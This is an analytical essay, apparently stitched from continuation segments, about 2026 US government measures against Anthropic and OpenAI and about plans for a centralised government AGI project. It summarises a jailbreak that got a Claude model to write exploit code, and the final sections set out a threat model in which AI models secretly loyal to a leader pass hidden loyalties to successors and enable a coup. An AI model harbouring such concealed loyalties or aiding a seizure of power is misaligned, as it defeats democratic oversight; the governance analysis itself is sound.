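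On section 3252, Lin relied on the definition of supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a system. She read it as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its position openly. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters discussed none. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, Anthropic's counterpart in the negotiation.

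On due process, Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about the company's access to installed models if anyone had asked. She saw no emergency that justified acting without asking first. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she held that no amount of deference could help the government when officials had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage. Anthropic lost one claim, in which it cited the 1952 steel decision to argue that Trump had no power to order the government-wide ban. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Her March injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully, and she noted in August that her final relief would not stop the government from lawfully ending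 its contracts.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a conflict. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness".

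The same three D.C. Circuit judges decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Their reasoning depended on the wording of section 4713, which covers anyone who may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the system so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic.

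Neither definition requires bad intent. The majority wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". That reading made the government's case easy, because nobody disputed that Anthropic had insisted on limiting what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems posed a risk. The judges left it to Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology.

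The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the company was designated for refusing contract terms, not for its speech, a holding summarised in the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). It accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent security grounds. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with urgency.

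### Judge Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about what counts as a supply-chain risk. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's history in Congress, and concluded that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

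Her objection applies well beyond AI. If a company licensed a mapping program to the Army for 500 users, then by the majority's definition it would be "denying" the program to the 501st, and if the Pentagon thought the limit unreasonable, it might be able to exclude the company as a security risk. The Pentagon might never do this over a user limit, but the possibility would give it leverage in any negotiation.

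On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably hear this one. The case was still open in mid-November. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain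 under section 4713, even though Lin ruled the ban, the boycott and the other designation unlawful.

### Motive, effect and the five tests

Lin asked why the government had acted. The posts about arrogance and left-wing politics were central to that question, and the facts looked like retaliation. The majority asked only what Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's systems, so the posts were nearly irrelevant and much the same facts looked like lawful procurement.

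The difference between the statutes does not explain everything, because the majority also had to consider motive when it decided the speech claim. Anthropic had refused the terms and criticised the government in the same few weeks, so a judge could reasonably attribute the exclusion to either. The two courts also reviewed different measures. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government could not defend, while the majority considered only whether the Pentagon could keep a product out of its own systems, which is the easiest of these measures to justify.

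The majority also considered whether Anthropic's limits could interfere with military systems, but not whether excluding the company would entrench the government by making it harder to remove, which it had no reason to consider under section 4713. A ruler who wanted to punish a critic could therefore win under the majority's interpretation if the critic had some contractual power to refuse him. If a court upholds a takeover of AI compute under a similar law, its approval will be weak evidence that the takeover is protective.

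The targeting test gives a clearer answer than either ruling. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule applied to every AI supplier, so ending the contract of the one company that rejected it would pass the test. The wider measures fail because the government imposed the boycott on Anthropic alone, even though it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured the company partly because it had not supported Trump. He was not a neutral witness, but Trump's post had attacked the company's politics.

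The Pentagon's action also shows the warning sign that the Venice Commission identified in Turkey, a drastic, permanent measure where a mild one would have met the danger. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, and officials could have accepted. The exclusion fails the time-limit test because it has no end date. The six-month period in the orders was for the Pentagon to find a substitute and offered Anthropic no prospect of readmission.

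Due process was poor inside the Pentagon but better outside it. Anthropic had no hearing before the ban, but a judge suspended all three measures within four weeks of Trump's post, whereas many people the Turkish government dismissed waited years for a first decision. The judges were also independent enough of the government for rival oversight, because no president can dismiss them. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and earlier presidents appointed Lin and Henderson. Congress did less than the courts, as it received Hegseth's inadequate letters and did not ask for more information.

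Critics of the government continued to speak. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included Catholic theologians, retired military leaders and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Universities and opposition parties could still use Claude. The damage to debate is harder to measure, because companies rarely announce that they have decided not to criticise the government. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. At a hearing on 30 July, she asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

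## The 2026 federal order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's ban in court, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block every foreign national from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers within hours. The government again took no chips or weights. Unlike the Pentagon's measures, this order followed a report of a specific technical weakness that Anthropic could fix, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later, after the fix. That makes a safety motive more believable, although the department acted by private letter and gave Anthropic almost no chance to reply.

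### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting such weaknesses. A jailbreak, or way round the safeguards, could therefore make Fable 5 dangerous if it exposed the same abilities.

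Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier, found a jailbreak within days. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026).

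Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for unlicensed access, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including those on Anthropic's staff.

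Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It extended the order's effects to American customers, one of whom sued.

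Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps after talks with senior Anthropic staff. On 26 June he allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, and included their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline until he withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day.

### Competing accounts of the cause

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, publicly gave the government's version. He wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

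A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Administration officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been away at a wellness retreat. Both accounts of the request could be partly true. Officials who believe the danger is urgent may think a company is refusing when it asks for evidence before withdrawing its main product on such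 short notice.

The evidence Anthropic received was thin. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter did not describe the security problem, and officials had given only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had also reviewed a report and inferred that it was the basis for the order.

Anthropic then tested how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Eight other models, including older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability. If those tests were sound, Chinese intelligence could get at home anything it was denied by keeping foreigners away from Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce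 Department itself, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The government still had reason to worry. On the day of the release, Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic replied three days later that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Davies's claim, since he had reported only progress towards one. Wheatley could not establish whether the British work influenced the order. An official who knew of that work and then heard from the head of Amazon could reasonably have feared that the narrow jailbreak was the first of several.

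However, the order was poorly matched to the danger. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he also barred Canadians and Britons, and would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak. He restricted Mythos 5 as well, although its vetted users already had the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might expose. The most charitable explanation is that officials wanted Fable 5 offline quickly and used export law because it was available, even though it could only stop foreigners.

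### A private letter in place of a published rule

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical information to certain countries or users. Lutnick cited a regulation that covers items at "unacceptable risk" of reaching military intelligence in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the department to announce a licence requirement in the government's official gazette or notify a single company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. If the company then applies for a licence, the presumption is that the department will refuse.

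The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented, because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive answers and never see the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and that it has classified cloud computing as a service outside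 these rules.

The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable 5's abilities without obtaining its weights. It could do this through distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. But the analogy with ordinary software weakens this reply, because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the program.

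Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if people need them to build tools for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every foreigner from every use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about that. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access from abroad, a sign that its members thought existing law might not cover it.

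Anthropic could have appealed within 45 days, but only to an under secretary in the department that had issued the order. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, this official can refuse a hearing, and the order stays in force during the appeal unless the official suspends it. The under secretary must give written reasons for the decision, which is final within the department.

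Going to court would have been harder than usual. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls exempts them from the general law that companies use to challenge federal agencies. If a judge heard a case, the government could show the judge classified evidence that the company could not see.

One customer, Legion, sued anyway on 23 June. Legion is an American legal-technology company with Canadian developers working in Canada. It called its loss "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked a judge to cancel the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). So no court decided whether the order was lawful. The department could use the same power again, and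 could again avoid a ruling by settling with the company first.

A published rule would have bound every developer whose models met its description. The president must also notify a committee in each house of Congress before amending the export regulations, and explain why, but this duty does not cover private letters. The public learned the wording of Lutnick's letter only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The government would not have had to invite public comment on a published rule, because Congress has exempted export rules from that general requirement. But outsiders could have seen which models the rule covered and asked why it left others out.

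### A restriction that ended by agreement

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal that went well beyond this repair, according to Reuters reports by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman and in DW. Anthropic agreed to:

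- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a complaint;
- tell the government about malicious activity;
- work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately announced that it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with the testers, and set aside computing capacity for government research.

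The restriction was brief, but Lutnick's first letter set no end date, and the order would have continued for as long as his department remained dissatisfied. Truman's commerce secretary had the same discretion over the steel mills in 1952. An order that expired after 30 days unless a court extended it would have covered the whole episode, and the department would have had to prove its case in court to get more time.

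The quick ending still counts in the government's favour. A government that simply wanted to ruin Anthropic would have had little reason to accept a fix after two and a half weeks. It could have rejected the new classifier as inadequate, since no developer can promise unbreakable safeguards. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) also reports that officials told Anthropic during the talks they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

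A government that wanted influence over Anthropic might have ended the order just as quickly. Each day offline cost the company sales and gave its competitors time, which gave officials a great deal of bargaining power. They obtained promises about models that did not yet exist. Lutnick's letter of 26 June recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that on 30 June he wrote publicly that the department had been ensuring Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean much more than fixing a jailbreak.

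Anthropic had already been letting government partners test its models for nearly two years, and Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, so the company may have given up little that it wanted to keep. But before June, it could have ended the testing at the risk of an argument, whereas now it risked losing permission to offer its best models to anyone abroad. The promises that resulted from the 18-day order have no published end date and may bind the company for years.

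### From an order to a request

The government already had a plan for reviewing new models when it sent the letter. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, after classified tests of their cyber abilities.

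Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also specified that nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But it left agencies' other legal powers untouched, and Lutnick used one of them ten days later. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that its June release would be the first test of the new approach.

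Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies had access when the preview began on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI supplied names and the government responded to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that approval would come "on a customer by customer basis".

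OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary and temporary. It also objected to this kind of government access process becoming the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from government leaders. Altman said the company had made many changes during talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026).

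It is hard to know how freely OpenAI agreed. The request came less than two weeks after Lutnick had forced a competitor's best models offline, so OpenAI could guess what might happen if it refused. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

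The one safety advantage of an informal regime is speed. Models were improving faster than agencies could write rules, and a phone call and a short delay do less harm than a bad regulation that lasts for years. The weakness is that outsiders cannot tell how officials choose. If the government approves customers one at a time, it can give allied companies several weeks with a better model while their competitors wait. No published account shows that officials did this with GPT-5.6, but they also published no criteria, so an excluded company would have struggled to prove favouritism.

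### The order on the five tests

The request to OpenAI is the best evidence that the government was not simply pursuing Anthropic. Officials limited GPT-5.6, which had cyber abilities close to those of Mythos 5, even though OpenAI was not in a public feud with the Pentagon. But OpenAI was still treated better, since it received a request before its launch and could negotiate, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties three days after launching. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth also celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, which made a neutral motive harder to believe.

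The targeting result is therefore mixed, and even equal treatment would not have been fully reassuring. The test is of little use against a government that gradually gains influence over every developer's releases, because such a government treats all developers alike until it has a reason to single one out.

Anthropic received less due process than in the Pentagon dispute. It had little notice, saw little evidence and could appeal only to the department that had issued the order. Oversight was also weak, because the government scientists who checked the safeguards worked for that same department. A letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), said the order raised important questions for the wider American AI industry. A letter is a modest form of oversight, and the department and Anthropic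 settled the matter before Congress or the courts could do much more.

Political opponents could still speak out and use other AI models, including older versions of Claude. Lutnick's order affected foreign researchers more. It treated a foreign graduate student at an American university the same as a foreign intelligence officer. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warned that some of them might be the people the company needed to fix the weakness. Those employees regained permission to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, but the first outside organisations to get it back were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Project Glasswing's international partners were still waiting on 30 June.

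Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July restored ordinary access for most academics, though its safeguards still sent some questions about biology and cybersecurity to an older model. During the ban, the order had also applied to the foreign nationals at Britain's AI Security Institute. They were unusually well placed to judge Lutnick's claim about the danger, because they had spent days testing Fable 5's safeguards and did not answer to him. But they would have needed a licence from his department to examine the model again.

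## Designs for a single American government AGI project

The federal actions of 2026 left AI development in private hands. Some researchers expect, and others want, the American government to replace the competing companies with a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A detailed 2025 safety plan for such a project deals mainly with accidents and leaves open what would stop the project's leaders from using a well-behaved model to stay in power.

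### Where the idea came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024 with a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to overtake human researchers within a few years, and predicted that the government would come to see the technology as a military matter and have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

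One argument for a single project is that it would be easier to guard. RAND, an American research organisation, found that without government help, companies might be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. Another argument is that competition gives companies a reason to cut corners on safety. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping work, and no domestic competitor could take advantage of the pause, though foreign competitors still could.

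Aschenbrenner also argued that an elected government, with courts and an established chain of command, would be a safer custodian than a few chief executives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later used a similar argument against Anthropic. The argument is good as long as elections and courts work as well after the government has the technology as they did before.

### Centralising without nationalising

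Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and asks how to make a centralised government AGI project less dangerous if it happens. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development.

In a footnote, she suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to impose contracts on AI companies and direct chips and data centres to the project. The government might not need to buy or confiscate anything. Once the project had claimed enough chips and data centres, nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a ban from Congress or a change in who owned the companies. She notes that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

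Giving defence orders priority would be harder to challenge than confiscating chips. A company that still owned its chips might struggle to show that the government had taken anything, and so might have no claim to compensation. A laboratory that could not rent chips would be told only that defence orders came first.

### Seven safeguards, mostly against accidents

Most of Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards would carry warnings from engineers to a board that can stop the work. Technical teams would report on a fixed schedule, after each set increase in the compute used for a model, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which sends critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

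Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need increasingly senior approval, up to the board. The president could also order one.

At certain checkpoints, such as before training begins or before staff start using a new model internally, the technical team would have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a watertight safety case for a model far more advanced than today's, so she expects the project to need pauses.

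The AGI board would consist of civilian experts on AI risk. The proposal's main model for it is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but Congress would give the AGI board binding authority over the training of larger models and over some internal uses.

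The board's authority would cover technical safety but not strategy. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this limit partly to prevent the board from becoming too powerful, which is sensible. But if the president told the project to plan his party's election campaign with a model that had passed every safety check, the board would have no grounds to object. Its members might not be independent enough to object anyway, because under the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling the president could probably dismiss them at will. A cap on each party's seats gives little protection if the president can dismiss the opposition's members and leave their seats empty.

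Staff who raised safety concerns would have better protection than J. Robert Oppenheimer had in 1954, when he lost his security clearance. They could take a concern to a three-person panel outside their chain of command, stay anonymous by speaking through a representative, and appeal the result. The law already protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending this protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. An engineer who saw the project helping one party against another might still not be protected.

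She also proposes internal auditors, possibly under a special inspector general like the one who monitored American spending on rebuilding Afghanistan. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not help decide how to respond. The Pentagon's existing inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can see all but the secret parts of the reports within 60 days. An inspector who could read the logs of how leaders used the models might expose misuse as well as accidents.

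Another safeguard would cap how much AI systems speed up the project's research. If they made it 30 times faster, reviewing each month's work might take people 30 times as many hours, or more. The cap would also keep more people involved in the work, some of whom might refuse or report an improper order.

The plan comes closest to dealing with misuse in its list of crises to prepare for, which includes an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. The government might respond with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. This would protect the president from the project's staff, but it would help much less if the president, who commands the military, were leading the attempt.

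| Safeguard | Against accidents | Against misuse by leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent channels | Yes | Partly: staff can object, but mainly to technical dangers |
| Pauses and safety cases | Yes | Very little: a safe model can still serve a bad purpose |
| Board with binding authority | Yes | Very little: it has no say over strategic uses |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Yes | Partly: an inspector could report misuse to Congress |
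| Technology for checking international agreements | Yes, by making a joint slowdown easier to enforce | No |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Yes | Partly: it covers a coup by insiders, but not one led by the president |
| Limits on automated research | Yes | Partly: more people stay involved |

Some of the technology for checking compliance with agreements could also help a ruler. One type of chip would run only with a licence, so whoever issued the licences might be able to disable an opponent's computers.

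Hastings-Woodhouse calls the risk of concentrated power serious but puts it outside the scope of her work. She also suggests that a project might tolerate a higher chance of concentrated power than of irreversibly losing control of an AI. That could be the right priority, but the people deciding how much risk to accept would include those who stood to gain the power.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

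In Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, the AI researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. They identify three ways future AI systems could remove this check if those systems outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

AI systems could be openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then follow an illegal order that many soldiers would have refused. They would not have to replace the whole army to make a coup possible, since 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

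The head of an AI project could also have a model trained to appear neutral while secretly serving him. If AI systems were doing the project's research by then, he could tell them to build the same loyalty into their successors, and no other person would need to know. The loyalty could be very hard to detect. In one experiment, a team that could only question a model failed to find an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while teams with access to its training data succeeded.

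The remaining danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which gives them far better strategic advice and hacking tools than anyone else. They could use these to win elections, find legal loopholes or break into military computers. Their lead might grow quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A project with a four-month lead could then be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a model from about three years earlier.

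A single national project would make exclusive access more likely, because fewer independent developers would have their own frontier models and no competitors would push the project to sell its best ones. Outsiders would also fall too far behind to audit the project, so secret loyalties would be harder to find. The army and the civil service would depend on one supplier, and a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

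### Forethought's coup-proof plans

Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. It recommends four protections if a government goes ahead anyway.

To limit centralisation, the government should prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and let several organisations adapt and sell the models that the project trains. More people would then have access to advanced AI and be able to notice if something was wrong with it. However, whoever licenses the sellers could favour political friends, so the government would need to publish its licensing criteria.

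**Several bodies should oversee the project**, including legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries. Forethought also wants AI developers to share information with legislators from all major parties. A body drawn from both parties could still lack members who doubted the programme, as the committee that oversaw the atomic monopoly did.

**Formal rules on use.** The AI should follow the law and never serve the political interests of a person or party, and several groups should have access to its most advanced capabilities. Access would depend on how dangerous each capability is. People who secure critical systems would get hacking tools first. Military capabilities would stay within government, supervised by several bodies. Capabilities for planning and strategy would usually go to the public, or at least to representatives of every party. This addresses the fear that an opposition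 would have to compete against a government with much better AI. The rules would still be hard to write, because a model that helps a minister draft a policy also helps the minister's party.

**Checks between senior officials.** No one should be able to make major decisions alone. The legislature might have to approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders, and several officials might have to agree to the riskiest decisions. In the United States, requiring legislative approval for removals would probably fail in court. The Supreme Court held in 1926 that Congress could not require the president to get the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster, and its 2026 ruling strengthened the president's position further. Requiring several officials to agree also helps less if the president can replace anyone who refuses.

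Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that they would still help because some leaders would seize power only if given an easy opportunity. It also has some hope for contracts, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed the limits of that idea, because Hegseth could exclude the company. A single government project would have no outside supplier who could refuse.

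### Soft nationalisation

A government might never announce a project. In August 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued that full nationalisation was unlikely. Some AI companies were worth more than $1 trillion each, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their business. Cheng and Katzke also argued that the government cared more about controlling certain uses of AI than about owning it. They expected it to add one power after another as its security worries grew, a process they called soft nationalisation. They predicted this but did not recommend it.

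They sorted the possible powers into 13 groups. Officials could monitor a laboratory's daily work, vet its staff, restrict its customers, limit what it published, set its security rules or influence how it used its chips. Several of these powers, or milder versions of them, appeared in the government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

Tests designed for a single visible seizure can miss this kind of control:

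- There is no day on which the takeover begins, so nobody asks when it will end. Each power may have its own expiry date, and officials can renew one while another lapses.
- Each measure may fall on a different company for a different reason, which makes a pattern of favouritism hard to see.
- The owners keep their property, so they have nothing to claim compensation for. A court usually reviews only the measure in front of it, as the D.C. Circuit did with the exclusion of Claude.
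- Different agencies hold the powers, and different committees of Congress oversee those agencies. Every committee could do its job without anyone looking at the total.

An observer can deal with this by keeping one list of all the powers and who holds them, and applying the tests to the whole list each time it grows. The observer can also track how many independent officials would have to agree before a particular critic lost access to frontier AI. If that number falls from five to one over several years, control has become much more concentrated, even if every step was lawful.

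Cheng and Katzke may have underestimated what a frightened government would do. If officials believed that a company was about to build something that could overpower the state, a high share price would probably not stop them from taking the company over. The smaller powers would then be a step toward a full takeover, and officials would already know which of those powers worked.

### Academic access to government computing

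The Genesis Mission shows how an American government shares computing with researchers. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In his order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he told the energy secretary to combine federal supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but Trump did not use it to take over any company or ban private development.

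More than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission by July 2026, with over $5 billion in commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The first round of funding gave 342 organisations access to the shared platform, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). They included universities, companies and national laboratories. By October the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

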